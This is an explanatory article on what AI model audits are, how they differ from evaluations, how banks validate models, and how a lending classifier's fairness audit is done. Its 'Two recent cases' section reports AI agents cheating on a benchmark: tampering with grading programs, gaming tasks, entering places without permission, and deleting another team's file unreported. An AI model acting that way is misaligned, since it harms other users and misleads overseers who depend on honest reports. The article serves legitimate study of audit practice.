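# Auditing deployed AI models: what audits are for and how they are done today

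## What is a model audit, and how does it differ from an evaluation?

A model audit is an independent assessment of a named AI model or system against stated expectations. Its purpose is to hold someone accountable for the result. An evaluation is any measurement or analysis of a model's properties, regardless of who does it or what follows from it. Auditors get much of their evidence from evaluations, but many evaluations never become part of an audit.

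A *model* is the part of an AI product that developers train on data. It takes an input, such as a patient's record or a typed question, and returns an output. A *system* is the model plus everything around it that affects what happens in use, including the interface, the filters, the settings, and the rules about when a person steps in. A hospital's alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is a system. The model inside it may only turn a patient's readings into a number between 0 and 1. Someone still has to set the threshold at which the alarm rings, such as 0.6, and changing that threshold creates a different system with the same model.

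The sepsis model is a *classifier*: it assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories, here "sepsis likely" or "sepsis not likely". A *generative model*, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, produces open-ended text, images or other content. An auditor can learn a lot about a classifier like the sepsis model by counting its errors, because each answer can be checked against a record of what happened to the patient. Counting errors is harder with a generative model, because nobody has a complete list of the right answers to a request such as "explain my test results".

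The *developer* is the organisation that builds a model, and the *deployer* is the one that puts it to use. For the sepsis alarm, the developer might be a software company and the deployer a hospital. OpenAI is both the developer and the deployer of ChatGPT. Either can be the *auditee*, the organisation whose model, system or practices the auditors examine.

### Where the word comes from

"Audit" comes from the Latin *auditus*, a hearing. In *Auditing of AI*, a review of the field, Mökander (2023) traces it to Roman judicial hearings, where officials examined spoken accounts. In the Middle Ages, auditors checked the honesty of people who handled money. The modern history starts in 1844, when Britain's Joint Stock Companies Act required company directors to give investors audited financial statements. Shareholders in large companies could not watch the managers, so they wanted someone else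 to do it. Until the 1980s, auditors mostly compared past transactions with a fixed baseline. After that, they also began to check an organisation's processes for signs of future trouble.

Social scientists use "audit" differently, to mean a field experiment in which researchers randomly vary one characteristic of otherwise similar people, send those people (or just their documents) into a real situation, and see whether the outcome changes. They have run such studies since the 1950s, often to detect discrimination. In an example Mökander recounts, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) answered job advertisements with invented résumés under either white-sounding or black-sounding names. The white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks. The employers had not asked for the study and had no say in it.

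Some of the best-known work on algorithms is of this second kind. A 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru resembles the résumé studies, but it gave photographs to commercial image software instead of sending résumés to employers. They found that the software identified the gender of lighter-skinned men much more accurately than that of darker-skinned women.

The two traditions are hard to reconcile. Mökander cites the accounting scholar Michael Power, who sees comfort as the main product of a financial audit. Audit studies, by contrast, tend to be adversarial, and the people who run them often hope to expose an injustice and provoke a reaction. AI auditing has inherited both attitudes, which probably explains much of the trouble over definitions.

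### Two current definitions

Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, define an audit as an independent assessment of an identified target, through an evaluation against articulated expectations, with accountability as its explicit or implicit aim. *Independent* means operationally distinct from the team that engineered the system, so a separate team inside the same company can qualify. *Identified* means that the auditors name a specific target, ideally one in real use. If the real product is closed, they accept an audit of a stand-in, such as one of the exam-supervision product Proctorio that used OpenCV, the open-source software underneath it. They exclude studies of hypothetical models that researchers train to make a point, and papers on fairness in the abstract.

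*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) focuses on the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, and it draws finer distinctions between terms. *Evaluation* is any activity that measures, characterises or analyses the properties of models, systems or the organisations that operate them. *Verification* is checking whether a specific claim, commitment or property is true, such as a developer's figure for the computing power it used in training. *Assessment* covers work that involves either or both. An *audit* is an assessment in which a qualified party systematically examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, and gives assurance that its statements are accurate, that it meets the relevant standards, or both. The paper also proposes a scale of levels for how much assurance an audit provides.

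Both definitions require more than a measurement, but they differ on what the auditor examines and why. For Birhane and colleagues, the auditor examines a target, usually a product, model or dataset, so that someone can be held accountable for it. Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to examine an organisation and give outsiders justified confidence in it. For what they call frontier AI auditing, they also require the auditor to be a third party with deep, secure access to non-public information.

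Suppose a researcher sends ten thousand questions to a public chatbot and publishes the cases where its answers fall short of what the company promised in writing. This is an audit by the first definition but not frontier AI auditing by the second, though Brundage and colleagues agree that such outside work has value. The first definition draws on the audit study, and the second on the audit of annual accounts.

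For models already in use, the broader definition is more practical because it still applies when the auditee refuses to cooperate. But that definition depends on whether a test is meant to provide accountability, and readers often cannot tell the purpose of a published test.

### From a measurement to an audit

Suppose the developer of the sepsis alarm runs its model on 10,000 old hospital admissions, 500 of which involved sepsis (these numbers are invented). The model flags 400 of those 500, and the developer prints in a brochure that it catches 80% of cases. This test is an evaluation, and quite possibly a good one.

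A hospital then buys the alarm under a contract that says it must catch at least 75% of sepsis cases among the hospital's own patients. A year later, the hospital's board hires a firm that had no part in building or choosing the product. The firm first verifies the brochure's claim by repeating the developer's test, and again the alarm catches 400 out of 500 cases, or 80%. Next, the firm runs the installed version on the hospital's last 200 confirmed cases and counts 130 alarms, or 65%. The alarm fails to meet the contract's requirement, and the firm reports this to the board, which can switch the alarm off or make the developer repair it. The 80% figure is now one piece of evidence in the audit, showing that the model worked on the developer's data and that the problem arose between that test and its use on the wards.

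The arithmetic never changed. The audit added a named target, a criterion, independence and a consequence.

The audit examined the version running in this hospital, with the hospital's own alarm threshold. The developer's 80% figure came from a different set of patients.

The criterion was the 75% in the contract, but criteria can be less precise. Birhane and colleagues accept anything from a list of AI principles to a numerical threshold such as the four-fifths rule in hiring, under which each group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. *Purpose of Evaluation* (2024), from the US government's telecommunications agency, NTIA, distinguishes between assessing whether a system performs as its maker claims and judging it by independent standards. Checking claims tends to produce yes-or-no findings, and consumer protection law already provides remedies against false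 claims. However, this approach tests little if the developer claims little. Independent standards avoid that problem, but only where they have been written.

Often nobody has set a standard to audit against. Mökander, Schuett and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Large Language Models*, therefore distinguish compliance audits, which compare a system with a predefined standard, from risk audits, in which auditors ask open-ended questions about how the system works and what could go wrong. They doubt that compliance audits alone can give adequate assurance about large language models, the generative models behind chatbots, because these models have too many possible uses and the standards are immature. A risk audit has only a loose criterion ("no serious unmanaged risks"), so it is a borderline case under the definition of an audit.

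The consequence is the easiest element to forget. Miranda Bogen, who founded the AI Governance Lab at the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US non-profit, has seen audit and evaluation findings called interesting and then ignored while the product went ahead. In *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem*, Bogen (2025) recommends deciding in advance what will follow from each possible conclusion. The hospital had done that when it signed the contract.

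### Two recent cases

On December 1, 2026, the AI safety and security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of how models behave on its safety tests. The tracker covers 17 benchmarks (standardised tests) and holds reports on 78 model releases. The company's researchers write the tests, run new models on them and publish every result. They keep the test items private so that developers cannot train on them.

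*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a benchmark that measures how often AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, cheat on ordinary work. Cheating includes interfering with the program that grades the agent, meeting the letter of a task while defeating its point, and going somewhere the agent had no permission to go. In one run, an agent that had to free up space in file storage shared by several teams deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Google's older Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

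These are third-party evaluations of named models, which gives them two of the four elements. Lower scores are better, but there is no pass mark, so Google cannot tell from 8.0% whether its model passed, and no one has to act on a bad score. A generous reader of Birhane and colleagues could still count the tracker as an audit with an implicit aim of accountability, since it is reasonable to expect an agent not to cheat and a public ranking can embarrass a company into action. The same 8.0% would be evidence in an audit if a bank ruled that no agent with a rate above 5% may access customer accounts and had someone independent apply the rule.

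The opposite mistake is to call ordinary testing an audit. *SafeMed-R1* (Ding, Bian and colleagues, 2026) presents a medical language model built on Qwen3-32B. The model scored 81.3 on medical safety and 80.7 on medical ethics, in tests the paper calls "structured audits". The paper also describes an "adversarial audit", which tested the model with hostile requests and found about 3 to 5% less unsafe behaviour than in the base model. These tests have explicit criteria, such as avoiding high-risk dosing errors. But they are developers' evaluations in the terms above, because the team that built the model ran them and the scores don't determine whether a hospital can use it.

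The paper's subtitle also calls the model's safety and ethics alignment "clinician-audited", using the word in a different sense, to mean quality control on training data. Over two months, 160 physicians scored and corrected questions and worked answers for use in training, and kept 311,088 of 362,130 candidate items. This work provides little evidence about how the finished model behaves with patients. Ding and colleagues also suggest that hospitals could use the same tests to audit models from other vendors. That would count as an audit, provided the hospital decided in advance what score it needed.

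Bogen worries that legislators and companies adopt "auditing" or "red teaming" without saying which activity they mean, and end up with something that looks rigorous but misses the risk they cared about. Her team sorted hundreds of assessment efforts by how broad and how independent they were. By these measures, the bias audits of automated hiring tools required by New York City's Local Law 144 are narrow and fairly independent. They produce comparable numbers but are a poor way to discover new forms of discrimination. A company's own exploratory testing before release is broad but not at all independent. Neither approach is better in general, but Bogen warns that people who don't specify what they mean may all agree that audits are important, then find that some meant audits of frontier models and others meant audits of classifiers.

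### Internal, external and third-party auditors

Writers differ most in how they define an auditor's independence. Birhane and colleagues call an auditor internal if it has any contractual relationship with the audit target, and external if it has none. By this definition, an outside firm that a company hires is internal. They even classify as internal the "independent auditors" in Article 37 of the Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online platforms.

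Mökander and colleagues define an internal audit as one done by a function inside the company that reports to its board, and an external audit as one done by an independent third party. The New York law also uses the term "independent auditor". The AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, uses "third-party" only for audits by journalists, independent researchers and others who have no contract with the target.

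So when a developer pays a consultancy to audit its model, the consultancy is internal under one convention and external under another. It may qualify as independent under a statute, but AI Now would not count it as a third party.

People disagree about which auditors to call "independent" because they worry about different problems. Auditors working under contract can get access that outsiders can't, but the organisation being audited has usually chosen them and pays them. Auditors without a contract choose their own questions, but they struggle to get information, and companies sometimes retaliate against them. It is clearer to separate where an auditor comes from and who pays them. A *third-party auditor* comes from outside the organisation that built or runs the system, regardless of who pays. A reader of any audit should want to know both.

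### What auditors examine, and when

Mökander and colleagues propose auditing large language models on three layers, only one of which is the model itself. A *governance audit* examines how the organisation that develops the model manages quality and risk, what records it keeps of its design choices, and who is responsible when something fails. A *model audit* examines the model after its initial training and before anyone adapts it to a product, covering properties such as performance, robustness to unexpected inputs, truthfulness and how easily an attacker can extract training data. An *application audit* examines a product built on the model, including its compliance with the law and its effects over time.

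The layers exist because one company trains the model and many others build on it. The developer cannot foresee every use, and the companies building on the model cannot fix its training data. For example, a model that does well on TruthfulQA, a standard test of truthfulness with 817 questions from 38 areas, may still be unreliable in a specialised area. A clinic that builds a chatbot on such a model needs its own application audit, and it should be able to use the model audit's findings to decide what to check.

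Mökander and colleagues defend model audits against the objection that harm happens only in use, so auditors should stick to applications. They answer that some faults are best dealt with upstream, and that developers remain responsible for risks they could reasonably foresee. Brundage and colleagues go further, holding that an audit of a company building on a frontier model is fully credible only if someone has audited the model too. They warn of "abstraction error", which is drawing a conclusion about a whole system or company from a test of one part.

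In this scheme, model audits and application audits overlap for a single-purpose classifier. The sepsis model has one use, so auditors would test nearly the same things in both, but on different patients.

Audits also differ in timing. Birhane and colleagues distinguish audits before deployment, audits during a cycle of redesign and limited release, and audits after a system is in wide use. Early audits can still change the design, but they miss harms that arise only among real users, which later audits can find only after people have suffered them. Audits after deployment can be one-time snapshots or continuous, and Mökander and colleagues found that most existing procedures were snapshots.

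That is a serious limitation for systems that change often. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, so auditors should state the conditions under which a finding holds and treat it as expired when those conditions no longer hold. For example, if the hospital raises its alarm threshold from 0.6 to 0.7, last year's audit no longer describes the system in use.

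### Neighbouring terms

*Red-teaming* is deliberately probing or attacking a system to make it misbehave, with or without a particular harm in mind. *Certification* is a formal statement that a product or organisation meets a standard, typically based on an external audit. *Conformity assessment* is the procedure a provider uses to show, before a high-risk system goes into use, that the system meets the requirements of the EU's AI Act. When an independent third party takes part, Mökander and colleagues consider it an audit. *Monitoring* is continuing observation of a system in use, which can show that an earlier audit's findings no longer hold.

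A newer term, *embedded assessment*, describes an arrangement in which outside evaluators get employee-like access to a developer's internal systems, staff and documents. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (September 2026) recommends that developers begin hosting these assessments immediately. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes organising the work around confirming or refuting developers' safety claims, so much of it would be verification in the sense above.

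Finally, *alignment auditing* is a technical term from AI safety research for searching a model for hidden objectives, which are goals that the model acquired in training and that ordinary testing does not reveal. When developers do this to their own models for their own information, it is an evaluation.

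## What do developers and regulators want from an audit?

Developers and regulators both want audits to lower the risk that an AI system will do harm. Both also have other aims for audits, as do the customers, insurers and investors who rely on the results. An audit does not itself change a model, so it affects risk only through what people do because of it.

### How an audit can lower risk

The hospital's auditors found that its sepsis alarm caught 65% of cases when the contract required 75%. The board learned of the fault from the audit, and the contract let it demand a repair. Repairing a fault is a separate step from finding it, and usually falls to different people, since the auditors can't retrain the model. The right repair may not involve the model. If nurses have learned to silence the alarm, for example, a better model won't help much. Mökander points out that most accidents with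 engineered systems come from flawed requirements or mishandling, and few from broken components.

An audit can also influence a developer before it takes place. A developer who expects hospitals to check the alarm on their own patients has a reason to test it on similar patients first. That reason is weak if checks are rare or if failing one has no consequences for the developer.

Other hospitals that read the result can choose a different product, or keep the alarm and warn doctors not to assume a patient is well because it hasn't gone off. This makes their patients safer even though the model hasn't changed.

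An audit report also records who knew about a problem and when. If a patient dies after the alarm fails to ring, a court can use the report to see whether the developer and the board already knew about the missed cases. People who receive a bad report know this, so they find it harder to ignore.

Each of these effects depends on different people seeing the report. The developer can make repairs even if nobody else reads it, but other hospitals need to see a finding before they can adjust to it. All of this is reasoning about what audits should do, and it doesn't show what they actually do.

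### Where an audit fits in risk management

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary framework for managing AI risk. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage.

To *govern* is to decide who is responsible for AI risks, how much risk the organisation will tolerate, and how it will keep track of its systems. To *map* is to describe a system's purpose, its setting and the people it could hurt, which should be enough for a first decision on whether to go ahead. To *measure* is to test the system before deployment and regularly in use, and to record any risks the tests can't measure. To *manage* is to act on the results. The law firm Akin Gump summarises managing as putting resources where the impact is greatest, and replacing or switching off systems whose results don't match their intended purpose.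 An organisation repeats these steps throughout a system's life, and NIST doesn't require a fixed order.

NIST puts independent review under "measure", saying it can make testing more effective and reduce bias and conflicts of interest. It asks organisations to involve outside assessors, internal experts who weren't the system's front-line developers, or both.

But an audit depends on the other functions too. The hospital's auditors can't judge whether missing 35% of sepsis cases is acceptable until the hospital has written down how many missed cases it will tolerate. Their finding then helps patients only if someone acts on it, which is the work of "manage".

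Auditors can also use the framework as a criterion, for example by checking that a company keeps the inventory of AI systems that NIST recommends. They should record which version they used, because NIST is revising the framework. *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (NIST, 2023) now carries a notice that the White House told NIST in July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. The 2023 text has a category on workforce diversity, so a company could meet one version but not the other.

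### What each party wants

Developers want to find faults early, while repairs are cheap and few customers depend on the system. They also want customers to trust them, and a good result from an outside auditor is more persuasive than one from the company itself. Finally, they want legal protection. When someone sues a company for negligence, the court asks whether it took reasonable care, and an independent audit followed by prompt repairs is good evidence that it did. If the company ignored the audit's findings, the plaintiff can use them as good evidence of negligence.

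Deployers want assurance about a model they didn't build, in the form in which they run it. That form can affect the result of an audit even when the model is nominally the same. *Same Model, Different People* (Zhang and Chu, 2026) describes an experiment in which a language model with 24 billion parameters classified people in census records by employment status, and the results were audited by sex. When the model ran with full 32-bit arithmetic, the shares of men and women it selected differed by 5.67 percentage points, so it failed against a tolerance of 5. In a compact 8-bit format, of a kind companies use to run models more cheaply, the gap was 4.17 points and the model passed.

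The 8-bit version also selected 54% of people, compared with 45% for the 32-bit version, and it failed the same test when the researchers made it select the same share as the 32-bit version. Zhang and Chu don't conclude that 8-bit arithmetic is fairer, or that ordinary changes of precision routinely reverse audit results. Every result that switched between pass and fail at the original thresholds was close enough to the limit for sampling error to matter. Still, a deployer who runs the 8-bit version needs an audit of that version.

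Regulators want to know whether a system meets the law and whether the developer's claims are true, without employing an expert on every kind of model. Brundage and colleagues favour private auditors partly because governments may lack the expertise, staff or speed to do all the auditing themselves. The regulator then has to judge the auditors, which is a smaller job but still takes expertise. Brundage and colleagues would give that job to a specialised body, like the one that oversees the auditors of American public companies.

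Insurers and investors want information they can compare. An insurer that covers fifty hospitals with different sepsis alarms can't set fair premiums from fifty reports that each measure something different. Partly for this reason, Brundage and colleagues want every audit report to have the same structure, covering scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. Investors also worry that a company may have a hidden fault that will later cost it a lot of money.

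### Where these aims conflict

Suppose auditors discover a phrase that makes a bank's chatbot reveal other customers' account details. The developer wants a few weeks to fix the flaw before anyone publishes it. Immediate publication would show thieves how to get the details, but the customers would like to know about the flaw now.

Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors give the full report to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators, while the public gets a summary or a redacted version. This protects the secret, but the public then has to trust whoever did the redacting. Brundage and colleagues also complain that developers can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of today's assessments, and that outsiders can't tell whether someone has softened or withheld bad findings. A fixed publication deadline, which security researchers often use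 for software flaws, would work well for the chatbot but less well for a biased hiring model, because the repair might take a year and the applicants it rejects in the meantime have a strong claim to know about the bias.

Wanting legal protection can also conflict with wanting to find faults. A company that wants an audit mainly to show a court may prefer a narrow question, because it is more likely to produce a clean report. A manager who expects a bad report to turn up in a lawsuit may prefer no audit at all. Deployers have reason to want a broader audit, since they bear the consequences of any faults the auditors didn't look for.

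Insurers want auditors to run the same tests everywhere so that results can be compared, but an auditor who finds something odd should be free to investigate it in depth. Brundage and colleagues want both a standard process and auditors who can adjust the scope as they go. The most likely way to get both is to run a fixed set of tests on every system, leave some time for open-ended investigation, and keep the two sets of results separate.

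Mökander, drawing on Michael Power, notes that auditors must be independent of the auditee, yet audits work best when the two cooperate. Safety auditors rely on the auditee's active help and often struggle to get the evidence they need.

### How banks check their models

Banking has the longest experience with these problems. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, issued guidance on examining credit-scoring models in 1997 and on validating models in 2000. In 2011 the OCC and the Federal Reserve published *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which bankers call SR 11-7. The guidance covered any method that uses statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory to turn data into quantitative estimates, such as the chance that a borrower will default.

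Its guiding principle was *effective challenge*, meaning critical analysis by informed, objective people who can get a model changed. According to the Federal Reserve and OCC, this takes incentives, competence and influence. Challengers have better incentives when they work separately from the modellers and when the bank's pay and culture reward criticism. They need enough technical skill to do the analysis, and enough authority and support from senior managers to make the bank act on it. As a sign of influence, the agencies suggested looking for a pattern of cases where the bank changed a model, or how it used one, because of a validation.

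They also explained why a bank can't rely on a model's users to criticise it. Users seldom challenge an error that benefits them. A lending team that earns bonuses for new loans, for example, has little reason to complain that the model approves too many.

Banks call the checking itself *validation*. Validators assessed the model's design and the evidence for it, monitored the model in use, and compared its predictions with what later happened. Monitoring included counting how often staff overruled the model, because frequent overrides suggest that it needs revision. The agencies expected banks to review every model at least once a year. If validators found significant deficiencies, the bank was to forbid or tightly restrict the model's use until they were resolved.

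A bank that bought a model still had to validate its own use of the model. If the vendor kept the code secret, the bank could vary the inputs and watch the outputs, compare the model with another one, and check the predictions against its own customers' behaviour. The hospital's auditors made a similar check when they counted alarms among the hospital's own patients.

A good validation counts as an internal audit of a model under Birhane and colleagues' definition, but banks reserve the phrase "internal audit" for another team, which checks whether the validators are doing their job.

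On April 17, 2026, the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced this guidance. They announced the change in SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, keeps effective challenge, the main parts of validation and the expectation that banks will validate models they buy. Several other things changed:

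- The agencies now expect the guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The 2011 version applied to all the banks they supervised, though small ones could do less.
- The annual review has gone, and the frequency of validation now depends on the model.
- The definition of a model now leaves out simple arithmetic, such as that in spreadsheets. In 2011 the agencies had warned that spreadsheets built by users were particularly prone to error.
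- When a model performs badly, banks "generally consider" whether to adjust or rebuild it. The instruction to stop or tightly restrict the use of a seriously deficient model has no direct equivalent.
- Supervisors will not criticise a bank for failing to follow the guidance, although they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law that result from poor model management.

The last change probably matters most to validators. Before 2026, if the lending team ignored a validator, the validator could warn that the bank's examiners would object. That warning is now less persuasive, and influence was always the hardest of the three conditions to secure from inside a company.

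The revision doesn't cover generative AI or AI agents, which the agencies call "novel and rapidly evolving". It still covers a credit-scoring classifier that uses machine learning, but not a chatbot that advises borrowers. The agencies left controls for generative AI and agents to each bank's own risk management, and OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) mentions a plan to ask the industry how it uses these systems.

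The exclusion wasn't inevitable. In *Model Risk Management for Generative AI In Financial Institutions*, Bhattacharyya, Yu and colleagues (2025), all at Wells Fargo, a large US bank, had already set out how a bank could apply the 2011 guidance to generative models. Under their scheme, developers test the model first, and validators then review that work and run their own tests, with added checks for invented facts, offensive language and leaks of personal data. They acknowledge that this is harder than testing a credit-scoring model, because vendors share few details of how they built the model, people often have to grade the answers by hand, and randomness in the output can make it impossible to repeat a test exactly.

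On November 4, 2026, the OCC partly filled the gap with a framework for its own examiners, which it announced in OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the term the agency now uses for AI, following a recent executive order. In the framework, the OCC (2026) suggests basing the strength of controls on what could go wrong and how much the system can do unsupervised, regardless of how sophisticated the technology is. A simple program that can move money may deserve more scrutiny than an advanced model that only helps staff draft memos. The framework includes testing, internal audit and independent challenge, but the law firm Morrison Foerster advises its clients that it sets no supervisory expectations for banks.

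### What a finding is worth without a repair

The old rule against using a deficient model until it was fixed made sense, as a hypothetical example can show. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 AI systems have a serious fault, and an audit catches 60% of those but also wrongly flags 5% of the other 900.

The auditors then flag 60 of the faulty systems and miss 40. They also flag 45 of the 900 sound systems and pass the other 855. Of the 895 systems that get a clean report, 40 have the fault, so a hospital that buys only systems with clean reports cuts its risk of buying a faulty one from 10% to about 4.5%.

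Together, the 1,000 systems are as dangerous as before, because 100 of them still have the fault. If developers repair 80% of the faults the auditors found, they fix 48 systems, and 52 of the 1,000 (5.2%) still have a fault. In general, the share of systems left with a fault is *p*(1 − *dr*), where *p* is the share that had one at the start, *d* is the share of faults the audit detects, and *r* is the share of detected faults that someone repairs.

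| Faults detected | Detected faults repaired | Faulty systems left per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0% | 100 |
| 60% | 80% | 52 |
| 60% | 100% | 40 |
| 90% | 50% | 55 |
| 90% | 80% | 28 |

The share of faulty systems that get fixed is the share that audits detect multiplied by the share of those that developers repair. Out of 100 faulty systems, 55 remain if audits detect 90% and developers repair half of those, but 52 remain if audits detect only 60% and developers repair 80% of those. An unrepaired finding removes no risk unless someone stops using the system or uses it more carefully. If the prospect of an audit also makes developers cautious enough to build 80 faulty systems instead of 100, the number remaining in the second case falls from 52 to about 42.

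The false alarms are also a problem. Of the 105 systems the auditors flagged, 45 were sound, and a developer who has just spent a month looking for a fault that wasn't there may take the next finding less seriously.

### The expectation gap

Accountants use the term *expectation gap* for the difference between what the public thinks an audit promises and what it actually promises. Someone who hears that a hospital's alarm "passed an audit" may well conclude that the alarm is safe. The auditors promised only that they had examined one version of the system against particular criteria, with limited time and access, and found no failure. In the invented example, about one in 22 systems with a clean report has a serious fault, even though the auditors did everything they said they would.

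In 2011 the Federal Reserve and OCC, which supervise banks, wrote that skilled modelling and robust validation could not eliminate model risk. They told banks to use other protections as well, such as limits on a model's use. The 2026 text contains a milder version of the warning.

Mökander draws a similar lesson from food safety, where audits have reduced incidents but never eliminated them. Safety audits can also turn into box-ticking, and the resulting false sense of security can make accidents more likely. Suppose that doctors who distrust the sepsis alarm check patients themselves, and so prevent two thirds of the harm a faulty alarm would do. Before the audit, a 10% chance of a fault is then only as dangerous as a 3.3% chance would be without those checks. After a clean report, the chance of a fault is 4.5%, but if the doctors stop checking, their patients are worse off than before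 the audit, even though the audit was accurate.

Mökander still values the comfort that audits produce, because regular and transparent procedures can build trust between parties with competing interests. That is fair as long as the comfort matches the evidence. If the developer repairs the hospital's alarm and it passes a second audit, the auditors could write that it met the 75% target on the patients they checked, at the current threshold, and that doctors should keep checking patients when the alarm stays silent.

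## How is a deployed model audited, step by step?

Birhane and colleagues divide an audit into four stages. Auditors work out what harm a system could do, choose the standard they will hold it to, measure its performance, and report the result to people who can act on it. Some audits skip a stage, and auditors often have to go back to an earlier one.

Suppose a lender takes applications for personal loans online. A classifier scores each application from 0 to 1, estimating the probability that a loan officer would find it sound after a full review. Applicants who score 0.8 or more get approval within an hour. The others wait about ten days for a loan officer, who may still approve them. After a year, the lender's board hires an outside firm to audit the classifier.

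### Discovering possible harms

*Harms discovery* is the stage where auditors decide what to audit for. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) includes an earlier task in this stage: establishing that there is an AI system to examine, which isn't always clear. For example, a loan applicant who waits ten days can't tell that a classifier put her in the slow queue.

Birhane and colleagues write that auditors can find harms through reports from the people affected and through their own investigation. At the lender, the auditors read a year of complaints and interview the loan officers. Several couples complain that they applied separately with similar incomes and only the man heard back within the hour. The officers say that some fast approvals went to people who plainly couldn't afford the loan. An engineer remembers a night when the system attached decisions to the wrong applicants' files.

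The auditors then decide which harms to measure, and for whom. The complaints are about waiting, so they count fast approvals. If they treated refusal as the harm and counted final approvals, they might find no problem, because officers later approve many of the women.

The auditors write a scope note that gives the version of the classifier, the threshold of 0.8, the groups they will compare and the harms they will test for. They also list the harms they considered but left out, because readers tend to assume that auditors checked anything not listed.

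Auditors have few software tools for this stage. *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (2024) surveyed 390 tools for AI auditing and found 184 for identifying and managing standards and 116 for analysing performance, but only 43 for discovering harms.

### Fixing the standard

A useful standard is specific enough that two auditors with the same data would reach the same conclusion. *Auditing AI Models for Verified Deployment under Semantic Specifications* (Bharadhwaj, Huang and colleagues, 2021) proposed writing standards the way software engineers write unit tests. Each test pairs a requirement with the conditions under which it must hold, such as accuracy above 95% on photographs of faces turned no more than a certain angle from the camera. The results go into a specification sheet that accompanies the model, so a user can check whether a new photograph is within the range the auditors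 verified.

The lender's auditors and board agree on this requirement: among applications for personal loans from July to September, the *impact ratio* between men and women must be at least 0.8. The impact ratio is the rate at which the classifier selects one group, divided by the rate for the most-selected group:

impact ratio = (selected in group ÷ all in group) ÷ (highest such rate in any group)

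The 0.8 comes from the *four-fifths rule* in American hiring guidelines issued in 1978. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, or EEOC (2024), describes it as a rule of thumb under which federal enforcement agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. A smaller difference can still count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant. A larger one may not count if the numbers are small or if special recruiting has made the applicant pool unusual. A ratio below 0.8 is therefore a reason to investigate a possible disparity, which can also exist when the ratio is higher.

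The legal standing of the guidelines is now in doubt. In June 2026 the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the EEOC's regulations on validation studies and affirmative action are unlawful. According to the Justice Department, the guidelines pressured employers to discriminate by race, because employers could be liable for unequal outcomes whatever their likely intent. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that the opinion doesn't amend the underlying statute or end claims by private parties or under state law. The EEOC has since proposed withdrawing decades-old hiring guidelines, as Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports, and has sent the proposal to the White House for review.

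An auditor can still use 0.8 as a criterion. New York City's own law, for example, requires impact ratios in audits of automated hiring tools. But this audit is about lending, so the lender's board has borrowed the number from hiring and should say so in the report.

The written standard also needs to specify who decides whether an application is sound, how large the sample will be, and what the lender will do after each possible result. These points are much easier to agree on before anyone has seen the results.

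### Measuring errors

The auditors draw a random sample of the quarter's applications, 200 from men and 200 from women. Loan officers review all 400 in full, without seeing what the classifier decided. Checking repayment records would be less work, but those records cover only people who got a loan, and the auditors also need to know about people who didn't.

They count the results in a *confusion matrix*, a table that compares the classifier's decisions with the right answers:

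| | Officers find it sound | Officers find it unsound |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier selects it | 90 true positives (TP) | 15 false positives (FP) |
| Classifier doesn't select it | 90 false negatives (FN) | 205 true negatives (TN) |

Several measures follow from these four counts, and the auditors calculate each one separately for men and women.

| Measure | Formula | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
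| Selection rate | (TP + FP) ÷ all | 60/200 = 30% | 45/200 = 22.5% |
| Sensitivity | TP ÷ (TP + FN) | 54/100 = 54% | 36/80 = 45% |
| Specificity | TN ÷ (TN + FP) | 94/100 = 94% | 111/120 = 92.5% |
| Positive predictive value | TP ÷ (TP + FP) | 54/60 = 90% | 36/45 = 80% |

*Sensitivity* is the share of sound applications that the classifier selects. The 80% in the sepsis alarm's brochure was a sensitivity. *Specificity* is the share of unsound applications that the classifier leaves for the officers. *Positive predictive value* is the share of selected applications that are sound, which matters most to a lender worried about bad loans.

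Positive predictive value depends heavily on the prevalence of what is being detected. The sepsis alarm caught 400 of 500 cases among 10,000 admissions. If its specificity is 90%, it also goes off for 950 of the 9,500 patients without sepsis, so only 400 of its 1,350 alarms, or 30%, are real. On a ward where half the patients have sepsis, the same sensitivity and specificity would make 89% of alarms real. An auditor who reports a positive predictive value should say what population it came from.

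*Calibration* concerns the scores themselves. A classifier is calibrated if, among applications with a score of *s*, a share *s* turn out to be sound:

P(sound | score = *s*) = *s*

Auditors group similar scores and compare the average score in each group with the share of applications that were sound. Suppose the selected applications have an average score of 0.88 for both sexes. The classifier then predicts about 53 sound applications among the 60 men it selected, and the officers found 54. Among the 45 women it selected, it predicts about 40, and the officers found 36. The classifier may be overconfident about women, although with only 45 applications the shortfall could easily be chance.

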